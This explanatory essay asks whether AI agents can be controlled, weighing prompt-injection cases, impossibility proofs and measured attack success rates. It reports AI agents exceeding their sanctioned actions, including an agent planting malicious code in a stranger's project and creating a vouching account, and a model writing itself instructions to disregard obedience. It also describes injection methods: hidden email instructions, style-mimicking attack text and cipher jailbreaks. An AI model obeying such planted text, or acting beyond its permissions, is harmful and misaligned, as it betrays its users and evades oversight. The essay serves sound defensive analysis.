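# Can AI agents be controlled? Absolute and probabilistic answers in the security debate

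## What does it mean to say that an AI agent can or cannot be controlled?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Companies sell agents that browse the web, write and run software, keep calendars and answer email. These tasks require an agent to process text that strangers wrote, so an attacker can misdirect it by planting a few sentences in a web page or email. The model processes them along with everything else, and the agent does what the attacker wanted. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the planted text arrives in a web page, email or file.

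Hardly anyone in computer security disputes that this happens, but people disagree about what follows from it. In the absolutist framing, an agent is controlled only if no possible input can make it fail. Nobody has shown that any present agent meets that standard, so on this view agents should not be used for anything that matters. In the probabilistic framing, control comes in degrees, and it is assessed by measuring how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. An organisation can then accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, as it does with fraud or fire.

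### One email from a stranger

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. An assistant that manages one person's email is a simple example. The developer writes standing instructions and a list of tools for searching the mailbox, opening a message and sending a message. The user types a request. A program joins these into one text and passes it to the model, which produces a continuation. If the continuation has the form of a tool call, such as "open message 14", ordinary software opens the message and adds its contents to the end of the text. The model then continues the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

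Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a worked example of the attack in November 2025. A user asks the assistant to read recent mail and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message looks like a vendor inquiry but also contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. The user cannot see these instructions, but the model receives them as ordinary text. If it then calls the send tool as instructed, the confidential emails go to the outside address. The drafts still appear as requested, so the user has little reason to check what else the assistant did.

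Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, attributes the problem to the fact that models follow instructions in content, which is also what makes them useful. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the person talking to a model gets it to break its own rules. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor, whereas prompt injection makes the user's own assistant act against the user's interests.

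Working products have failed in this way. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find holes in the agent inside its Atlas browser. The attacker planted an email in a test inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation, and never wrote the reply. OpenAI then used attacks of this kind to retrain the agent.

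### Why SQL injection had a cure

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Carelessly written programs used to insert a visitor's text directly into a SQL command, so the database could run part of the visitor's data as an instruction. Suppose a mail archive runs the query `SELECT * FROM mail WHERE sender = 'anna'`, with the name taken from a search box. A visitor who types `anna' OR 'a'='a` turns the condition into `sender = 'anna' OR 'a'='a'`, which is true of every row, and the database returns the whole archive.

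A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program first sends the command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before receiving the visitor's text. That text then fills the blank as a value. Whatever the visitor types, the database treats it only as a sender's name to look up, so an attack matches no sender. No one has to recognise the attack, because the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command.

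*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that it is dangerous to assume, as many security professionals do, that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way as SQL injection. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries restore that distinction where careless code has blurred it. A language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence of tokens. Developers can label some passages as data, train the model to give priority to others, or use a classifier to check the input for attacks. David C, the post's author and the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, regards all of these as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

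Modern models do receive their text with markers showing which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, and training gives those markers some influence. But Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, reports research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which found that models identify the source of text largely by its style, sometimes more than by the markers around it. Attack text written in the style of a model's own private reasoning worked far more often than the same content in plainer words. The boundary between sources is therefore a learned tendency that an attacker can exploit by imitating a style, unlike the separation in a parameterised query, which does not depend on how the input is written.

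A second difficulty would remain even if there were a perfect way to mark data as data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. Whether the assistant should act on it depends on whether the approval is real, and an assistant that ignored all such statements would also ignore the true ones. To test current tools, they wrote 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to send a reply, and in the other it only mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors did about as well as chance at telling the versions apart. When a user asked Llama 3.3, an open model, only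 to summarize the emails, it sent a reply to 54% of those with the false claim and to almost 50% of the others, so most of its failures did not depend on the false claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests.

David C suggests comparing the problem to a confused deputy instead of code injection. In computer security, a deputy is a program that holds privileges and acts for others, and it is confused when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its own on their behalf. The stranger who wrote to the email assistant has no access to the mailbox, but can get in through the assistant, which does. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check who authorized each request. A language model is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable", because it would have to make that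 check with the same machinery that the attacker is manipulating.

To live with the problem, David C advises teams to put deterministic safeguards around the model, meaning limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs, such as withholding a permission. Teams should also make attacks harder and log enough to notice the failed attempts that usually come before a successful one. He passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A random correspondent cannot forward the user's mail, so an assistant processing that correspondent's message should not be able to either. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be unsuitable for it. David C fears a repeat of the 2000s, when websites adopted SQL long before most of them had dealt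 with SQL injection, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

### Three claims under one word

"Control" covers at least three claims, so an expert who says that nobody can control an agent and another who says that a company controls its agents well enough may both be right. To distinguish these claims, let *x* be any input, *M(x)* the action that the model proposes in response, and *S* the software that carries out or refuses each proposed action.

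The strongest claim, and the one made in the absolutist framing, is that the model is immune, meaning that *M(x)* is harmless for every *x*. Nothing a stranger wrote could lead the email assistant even to propose forwarding confidential mail.

Containment is a claim about the software around the model. It holds if, for every proposal *p*, whatever produced it, the result *S(p)* is not on a list of forbidden actions. If the mail server refuses to send anything outside the company, confidential mail stays inside even when an attacker fools the assistant. Containment can therefore be absolute however gullible the model is, because the claim doesn't depend on what the model proposes. However, someone must write the list in terms that software can check. Software can check a ban on mail to outside addresses, but not a ban on misleading summaries, which a stranger's email might well cause the assistant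 to write.

Control can also mean bounded failure, where the probability that the system carries out a forbidden action against an adversary *A* is at most some number ε. The strength of this claim depends on both the adversary and ε, so both must be stated. A failure rate measured against unmotivated volunteers who send one email each is a poor guide to the rate against a criminal group that can try ten thousand variations and keep the best.

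These claims require different evidence. One successful attack email disproves immunity, but the other two claims still hold if the software stopped the resulting action and the failure rate is still below ε. A long run of failed emails supports a bound on the failure rate but doesn't prove immunity. Training doesn't establish immunity either. Christodorescu and colleagues note that training a model never to do something gives developers only a probabilistic guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. They compare this with the processor feature that stops a machine from running data as code, and ask how useful a defence would be if that feature worked only most of the time.

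In a 2026 experiment, Fernando Irarrázaval connected an assistant to an email address, gave it a file of secrets, and invited the public to extract them by email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt contained a short list of rules, including never to reveal credentials because of something in an email. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret. This would put the success rate below roughly 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence if the attempts were independent draws from the attackers one worries about, but they were not. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) warns that a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent twenty variations at once. Willison (2026) took the result as a sign that the AI labs' training is working, but still would not let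 such an assistant near anything irreversible, since 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a cleverer attempt would fail. Both judgments are reasonable, because the first concerns bounded failure and the second concerns immunity.

### Two threats

The adversary discussed so far is an outsider. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term agent hijacking for cases in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in. The definition in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* specifies that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model.

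An agent can also do harm with no third party involved. A January 2026 US government request for information on agent security lists hijacking and deliberately planted backdoors, and separately lists uncompromised models that still threaten a system's security (Federal Register, 2026). It mentions specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way its author did not intend, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. For example, an email assistant told to clear the backlog by noon might archive a hundred complaints unopened and, in a worse case, hide this from its operators.

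This threat is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking exercises in which the agents had open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. Across 122 attempts, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, which Willison recounts, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and set up a second account to vouch for the first. The institute was uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. The agent was trying to complete its exercise, and nobody had injected malicious instructions.

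The two threats call for different precautions. Dropping the assistant's privileges whenever it reads a stranger's text does nothing about an assistant that misbehaves while carrying out its user's own request. A mail server that refuses to send to outside addresses works against both threats, because it blocks the action regardless of why the model proposed it. Occasionally the two threats are hard to tell apart. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a model in training, while summarising its own work so that it could continue from a shorter text, had added instructions freeing itself from any duty to obey companies or governments. In form, this is a prompt injection written by the model itself. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards.

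### Who holds which position

The security writer Bruce Schneier comes closest to the absolutist framing. After a demonstration in which a poisoned document made ChatGPT search a user's files for passwords to other services, Schneier (2025) wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In January 2026, he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan went further, writing in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that vendors can block particular attacks once they know them, but that general safeguards are impossible with today's language models. Their claim also covers jailbreaks, which they count as prompt injection.

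The absolute answer is also less final than it sounds. The same essay calls prompt injection unsolvable but admits a paragraph later that nobody knows whether a model immune to it is possible, so the first claim can only be about present designs. The essay also does not conclude that people should do without agents. It suggests that an agent can have only two of three qualities at once: speed, intelligence and security. For a drive-through restaurant, it recommends an agent trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager. A month later, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) repeated that current technology offers no fix, and argued for defences that assume the attacker will get in and try to stop the attack at each later step. The paper calls this systematic risk management, an approach that does not fit a purely absolute view.

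Willison asks for containment rather than guardrails, the filters and classifiers that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. He is often taken for an absolutist too, partly because he has so little patience with guardrails. Vendors advertise that theirs catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. When Anthropic added a classifier to its coding agent in March 2026 to approve or refuse each action, he was unconvinced, arguing that a defence made of AI is non-deterministic by nature. He quotes with approval a principle from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". This requirement is absolute, but an agent could meet it even if its model were very easily fooled.

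Sander Schulhoff, who ran a public competition that collected more than 600,000 attack prompts, is harsher still about the security products on sale. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he writes, "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." But he tells most companies not to worry, because a chatbot with no tools can do little damage and a coding agent in a sandbox can do not much more. He worries mainly about assistants that can both read and send email.

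David C and the NCSC hold that, as far as anyone can tell, models will always be confusable. Their remedy is therefore probabilistic. It aims to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and they advise buyers to distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

The companies that sell agents describe their aim as reducing risk. OpenAI concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees challenging, compares the problem to online scams, and promises to materially reduce the real-world danger. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune and that even a 1% success rate for attackers is a meaningful risk. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, it was describing its new model Opus 5 as nearly immune inside its own software, after a browser test in which no attack succeeded. That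 test covered a finite set of scenarios, so it supports only the weakest of the three claims, while the word "immune" implies the strongest.

Still, neither company relies on the model alone. OpenAI's stated goal is to lower the odds of a successful attack, but it also recommends containment. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes fool the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds.

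Almost everyone in the debate accepts that today's models are not immune to attack, and almost everyone wants some fixed limits around them. They disagree about actions that both the user and an attacker might want, such as sending an email. Under the principle that Willison endorses, the assistant can no longer send email once it has read a stranger's message, so the user gives up some convenience every day to guard against an attack that may never come. OpenAI still lets the assistant send email, but trains the model to resist attacks and asks the user to confirm before the message goes.

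## Does openness to any input make control impossible?

The usual argument that nobody can control an AI agent starts from how open it is to strangers. In four steps, it runs:

1. An agent that reads email or web pages can receive any text at all, so its possible inputs are unlimited.
2. Its developers can test only finitely many of them.
3. The attacker chooses what the agent reads, so it does not help that nearly all texts are harmless.
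4. Some input will therefore make the agent fail, and sooner or later an attacker will send it.

Bruce Schneier wrote in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that individual prompt injection attacks are easy to prevent once people know about them, but that there are infinitely many and "no way to block them as a class" (as reported in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*).

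The first three steps are true, apart from the technicality that the number of possible inputs is finite, because every model has a limit on input length. But if a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them, the number of possible inputs is a 1 followed by five million zeros, which is too many to test.

Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps, which show that testing cannot prove an agent immune, not that it is vulnerable. A parameterised query also accepts any string, but programmers know without testing that it handles every one correctly, because no string can change the command's structure. Schneier's own comparison of prompt injection to a flaw in old telephone networks supports this objection. Those networks carried commands to the switch along the same path as voices, so a caller who produced the right tones could operate the switch. Phone companies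 fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, which stopped callers from operating the switch without limiting the sounds they could make.

So the argument needs a further premise, that nobody can build a comparable separation, or any other general defence, for a language model. Schneier and Raghavan come close to stating this premise in an October 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025). They write that models have no way to mark a token's privileges, and that attackers can get around every proposed substitute. For example, if developers put delimiters around untrusted text, attackers can write delimiters too. This explains why known defences can be bypassed, but it does not show that every possible defence can be. In January 2026 they wrote in IEEE Spectrum that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science", which leaves open the possibility of such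 advances.

Showing that there is no way, and not just that nobody has found one, takes a proof. Researchers have published proofs about what algorithms can decide, what an agent can know, and what a prompt can draw out of a model or hide from a filter. None of them establishes step 4 for agents as companies deploy them. Most show only that a safeguard cannot both stop everything harmful and let through everything legitimate.

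### What no algorithm can decide

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program will stop when given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, running forever if the checker predicts a stop and stopping otherwise. When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's prediction about it is therefore wrong.

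In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues turned this into an argument about AI. They asked whether an algorithm could decide if running a program will harm people. For any program, one can build a longer one that runs it and then performs an action known to harm people. The longer program does harm exactly when the original one stops. A reliable harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

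The proof assumes that the checker must work for every possible program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which itself argues that powerful AI cannot be contained, quotes the proof and notes that it applies only to arbitrary programs. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular program, as they have for an entire operating-system kernel. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that formal verification suits restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people would not accept such restrictions on a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what people will want and does not follow from the theorem. They also concede that people use smartphones every day without any proof that the software is safe.

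Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this reasoning to language models. They used Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, which states that any question about what programs do is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. Since models write programs, no filter can correctly sort all the programs a model might write into permissible and impermissible. They admit that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have bounded outputs and limited memory, and they add a second argument that allows for bounded outputs.

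Suppose an attacker gets the email assistant to encode a confidential report before sending it, in a code that only the attacker can read. If the filter has to stop the report in every encoding the recipient can read, any innocent-looking message might be the report. A filter that cannot decode the messages has to block everything or nothing. This argument holds only if the model can encode the report accurately, which a model with a code interpreter can do. It does not apply to a rule about who may receive mail, because encoding the report does not change the recipient's address.

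### When a perfect guard exists

The fullest treatment is *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026), which asks when a guardrail can be perfect. Its mathematical model represents the language model as a generator that produces a string from a prompt and some random choices. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that takes a prompt and the resulting output and always finishes with a verdict, block or pass. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a guard can block everything or pass everything.

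Theorem 1 states that if the generator can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. Decidability is sufficient because if an algorithm decides which strings are forbidden, the guard can run it.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. Then an algorithm can decide whether any string *w* satisfies the policy. It tries prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the generator produces *w*. This search must end, because the generator can produce every string. The algorithm then gives the guard that prompt together with *w*, and the guard's verdict is correct because the guard is exact. If the policy is undecidable, no such algorithm exists, so neither does an exact guard. This holds whether the guard is a list of banned words or another language model.

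Developers also cannot solve the problem by patching individual errors. If a guard erred on only finitely many outputs, they could add a list of those outputs with the correct verdicts, and the guard would then be exact. An undecidable policy has no exact guard, so every guard for it errs on infinitely many outputs. A guard that passes no forbidden outputs must block infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that blocks no permitted outputs must pass infinitely many forbidden ones. Even a guard that uses randomness gives the wrong verdict at least half the time on some output.

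Whether a guard can always enforce a policy then depends on the policy. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a ban on false statements of arithmetic is not. A ban on programs that would do harm when run, the case closest to an agent that writes code, is also undecidable. Suppose the harm is deleting the user's mailbox. For any program, one can build a second that silently runs the first and then deletes the mailbox if the first ever finishes. A guard that could always tell from a program's text whether it would delete the mailbox could therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction, which is applied here to text that a model writes.

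### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

Amer and colleagues also prove a positive result. They replace the guard with a monitor, which is software that checks each action a running program attempts and can stop the program. The monitor stops the program before it takes any action on a list of forbidden actions, such as deleting the mailbox, and never interrupts a program that attempts none of them. Software can therefore enforce this rule exactly by checking a program's actions as it runs, although no algorithm can do so by reading the program's text.

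The halting problem is an obstacle for the guard, which has to predict what the program will do, but not for the monitor, which doesn't. If the silent computation at the start of the program runs forever, the program never attempts the deletion. If the computation finishes, the deletion is the next action, and the monitor blocks it.

This is containment, and it holds whatever the agent has read, provided that someone has named the harmful actions and the monitor can observe every action and stop it in time. It also fails when the harm lies in the content of an otherwise ordinary action. A monitor can block mail to outside addresses, but to enforce a rule against sending a colleague any script that would delete a mailbox when run, it has to judge the script before delivering it. It is then in the same position as the guard, although a second monitor on the colleague's computer could still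 stop the deletion when the script runs. The general theorem is that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden.

### How much undecidability proves about real agents

As Amer and colleagues point out, Theorem 1 does not apply to real models, because they stop at a length limit and so cannot produce every finite string. For any limit, the forbidden outputs form a finite set, and a guard could in principle look up each verdict in a table. For outputs of up to 1,000 tokens, with the vocabulary assumed earlier, the table would need more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. So an exact guard exists for every real model and every fixed policy, but the mathematics gives no practical way to find it.

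The theorem also puts no lower bound on the average error, because infinitely many mistakes can be a tiny share of what happens in use. If a finite collection of outputs covers more than 99.9999% of ordinary use, a guard can pass the permitted outputs in that collection and block everything else. That guard lets nothing forbidden through, even when an attacker writes the prompt, and in ordinary use it blocks a permitted output less than once in a million times. Such a guard exists for every policy, decidable or not. But someone has to judge each output in the collection, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every collection. A low average error is less reassuring for a guard that lets some forbidden outputs through, because an attacker will look for those outputs.

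In 1987 Fred Cohen published a similar impossibility result in computer security. He proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. People kept buying antivirus software because a scanner that misses some viruses is still useful.

These theorems have a more basic limit when applied to prompt injection, because they are about judging outputs, while step 4 is about whether a stranger's text can mislead the model. Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can recognise every message that would lead its recipient to do harm, but their proof assumes a recipient that exactly carries out any program it receives, with unlimited time and memory. They state that reading documents does not by itself make an agent such a recipient, and that being open to persuasion is a different matter.

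### Two emails with the same words

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their informal impossibility argument with a short theorem about what an agent can know. It covers cases like their travel-refund email, which claims a department head's approval. The approval could be real, or a fraudster could have written the same words. If everything available to the agent when it decides is identical in both situations, including its memory, its tool outputs and the results of any checks, it must pay with the same probability *q* in both.

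The attack succeeds with probability *q* when the approval is forged, and the agent wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *q* when it is real. These two error rates sum to 1, so at least one of them is always 50% or higher. If the agent always decides the same way, one of them is 100%. An agent that pays 90% of the time pays 90% of forged requests and refuses 10% of legitimate ones. Retraining it to pay only 2% of the time reduces the attack's success rate to 2%, but the agent then refuses 98% of legitimate requests.

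The same proof applies to a human clerk who has the same email and no other information, and to any future model, however capable. The result is therefore more durable than an argument about present designs. It is also less alarming, since companies already let clerks pay refunds.

When the two error rates sum to 1, the share of decisions that go wrong still depends on how many requests are forged. If one request in a thousand is forged, an agent that always pays makes one mistake per thousand requests, and an agent that always refuses makes 999. Which policy is better depends on how much a fraud costs and how many more forgeries arrive once fraudsters learn that they work.

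Clerks can usually check a request against other information. Suppose the agent can look up approvals in the company's expense system, which the fraudster cannot alter. It finds a record for the honest request and none for the forged one, so it can pay the first and refuse the second, and both error rates drop to zero. If the system is down 5% of the time, the agent is unable to tell the requests apart only during those outages. If it then pays with probability *q*, attack success is 0.05*q* and wrongful refusal is 0.05(1 − *q*), which sum to 0.05. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also mention cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, and asking the user, which works but makes the agent less autonomous.

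The theorem applies only if there are two situations that the agent cannot tell apart, and the paper says the theorem does not prove that every deployment has such a pair. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control, and which norm makes the action appropriate. The paper argues informally that such pairs are likely to be common, because attackers can invent new contexts without end while each check covers only some claims. This is plausible for an agent that acts alone on whatever strangers tell it, but much less so for one whose important actions all depend on records that strangers cannot write to. In the paper's own red-team experiment, attackers often forged earlier messages from the user, which a search of the user's sent mail could have exposed.

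An agent can also refuse to act on any claim it cannot verify, which sets *q* to 0. It will then never pay out on a forged approval, but it will also refuse every honest request it cannot check.

### Drawing out rare behaviour

Two other papers go at step 4 more directly, by trying to show that the bad input must exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the text that a model produces as a mixture:

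*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ is a distribution of badly behaved text, *P*₊ is a distribution of well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Training against a behaviour makes α small but perhaps not zero. The odds of bad to good start at α/(1 − α), and by Bayes' rule a prompt multiplies them by *P*₋(prompt)/*P*₊(prompt). An attacker therefore looks for a prompt that is much more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊.

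Suppose each sentence of such text multiplies the odds by about eᵝ, where β measures how different the two parts are. The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences, and the attacker can overcome even a minute α quickly. The theorem scores behaviour from −1 to +1 and assumes that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

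(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. At the low end of both ranges, α is about 1 in 66 million, and with ε at 0.1 the formula implies that an attacker needs between four and five sentences. If further training made the behaviour another 66 million times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than four more sentences. If the model instead wrote 1,000 answers and kept the best-behaved one, the attacker would need between one and two more.

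They tested this on Llama 2 13B chat by fine-tuning a copy to express disagreeable views, generating text with the copy, and feeding that text to the original. The original took on the same behaviour after about three sentences, close to the prediction. A protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

According to the abstract, the result holds for any behaviour with a finite probability. But the theorem also requires the model to contain a bad part that stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt grows. A model may give some tiny probability to every possible sentence without containing such a part. Wolf and colleagues could not extract one from a real model, so they used a fine-tuned copy in its place.

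Training might also change β. If a model has learned from many transcripts in which someone supplies hostile text and the assistant declines to join in, its well-behaved part also gives such text a fair probability, so each sentence shifts the odds less. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the usual training on human feedback instead raised β, because they measured a value five times higher in the chat model than in the version without that training. Their measurement was on a 2023 model, so it cannot settle the question for current ones.

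*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves, without assuming a mixture, that GPT-type transformers are surjective for almost all settings of their parameters, meaning that every output results from some input. Safety training should therefore not be expected to remove this property. One standard building block shows why. It computes *g*(*x*) = *f*(LN(*x*)) + *x*, where LN rescales its input to a limited size, so *f*(LN(*x*)) stays bounded while the added *x* can be arbitrarily large. To produce a target *y*, one needs an *x* equal to *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). Because *f*(LN(*x*)) is bounded, that expression always lies in a ball of fixed radius around *y*. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required input.

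In this theorem, *x* is a vector of real numbers, but someone who writes an email can produce only the vectors that correspond to tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that even if an input exists, there may be no efficient way to find it.

The existence of an input that makes an agent issue a harmful command is weak evidence that the agent can't be controlled. An email assistant has to be able to produce the command that forwards a confidential file, because its user may ask for exactly that. A more relevant proof would show that a stranger's email can trigger the command when the rest of the input contains the developer's instructions and the user's harmless request. Jiang and Haghtalab instead let the attacker choose the entire input. Wolf and colleagues do consider a fixed protective prompt, and find that the attack text need only grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length, but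 this result requires stronger versions of their assumptions about the mixture.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Since real outputs are bounded, an exact guard exists, but running it can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Companies normally want a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, provided that a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle exists.

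The maker of a time-lock puzzle can create it quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of time to solve it. In the classic version, the solution is `r^(2^t) mod n`, the remainder when `r^(2^t)` is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with *r* and repeatedly square the result and take the remainder, *t* times in all. With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, that means ten squarings. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can calculate 6 × 10 = 60, replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder when divided by 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 at once. With very large primes and a very large *t*, the shortcut still takes moments, while repeated squaring can take as long as the maker likes.

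The attacker encrypts a malicious instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like random digits. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random digits to choose among possible next words. The attacker replaces those digits with the encrypted instruction, so the finished prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot detect that the prompt contains a hidden instruction.

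Two of the assumptions are realistic. Cryptographers widely accept that such puzzles exist, and commercial filters do tend to be smaller than the models they protect. But the attack also requires the model to look for hidden puzzles in its prompts without being told to, and there is no evidence that any agent in use does this. An attacker could write the decoding instructions into the email, but then a filter could read them too. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have been exploited before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that looked like a theoretical edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Similar but cruder attacks already exist. Jiang and Haghtalab list published jailbreaks that put the request in cipher, which a more capable model can read but the filter may not.

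Ball and colleagues conclude from this that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. Their theorem supports only the weaker claim that filters cannot make every possible model safe. Another of their theorems, about filtering outputs, holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, but it concerns cases where harm is hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. It is easy to tell, for instance, whether an email is addressed to someone outside the company. Their own example of a hard case is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the firm away from certain kinds of client.

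## How often do attacks succeed, and when is a low rate good enough?

Researchers and AI companies have tried to measure the odds that a stranger's email will fool a particular assistant, which these proofs don't provide. Their results range from zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model.

Simon Willison doubts that any attack success rate above zero should reassure anyone. In September 2025 *The Economist* suggested that people who build on language models should think like Victorian engineers, who could not trust the quality of their iron and so used more of it than they needed. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, mostly agreed, but made an exception for security, where "99% is a failing grade". If one attack in a hundred gets through, he argues, an attacker will find it. Faulty iron is less of a problem because nobody is searching for it to exploit it. Willison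 would rather remove one of the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. He thinks the last is generally the easiest to remove.

Attackers search for attacks that work, and whether a 1% success rate means they are bound to find one depends on what the 1% is a percentage of. Some published rates are the share of attempts that succeed. Others are the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which can be far higher.

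### Does persistence always pay?

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 459. Lowering *p* to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance to about 4,600. If attempts worked like this, Willison would be right about every rate above zero, and better training would only delay attackers.

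Figures from a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan can be used to check the formula. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people refine attacks on AI models, and it built the benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic describes the benchmark in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the testing report it published with the model in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

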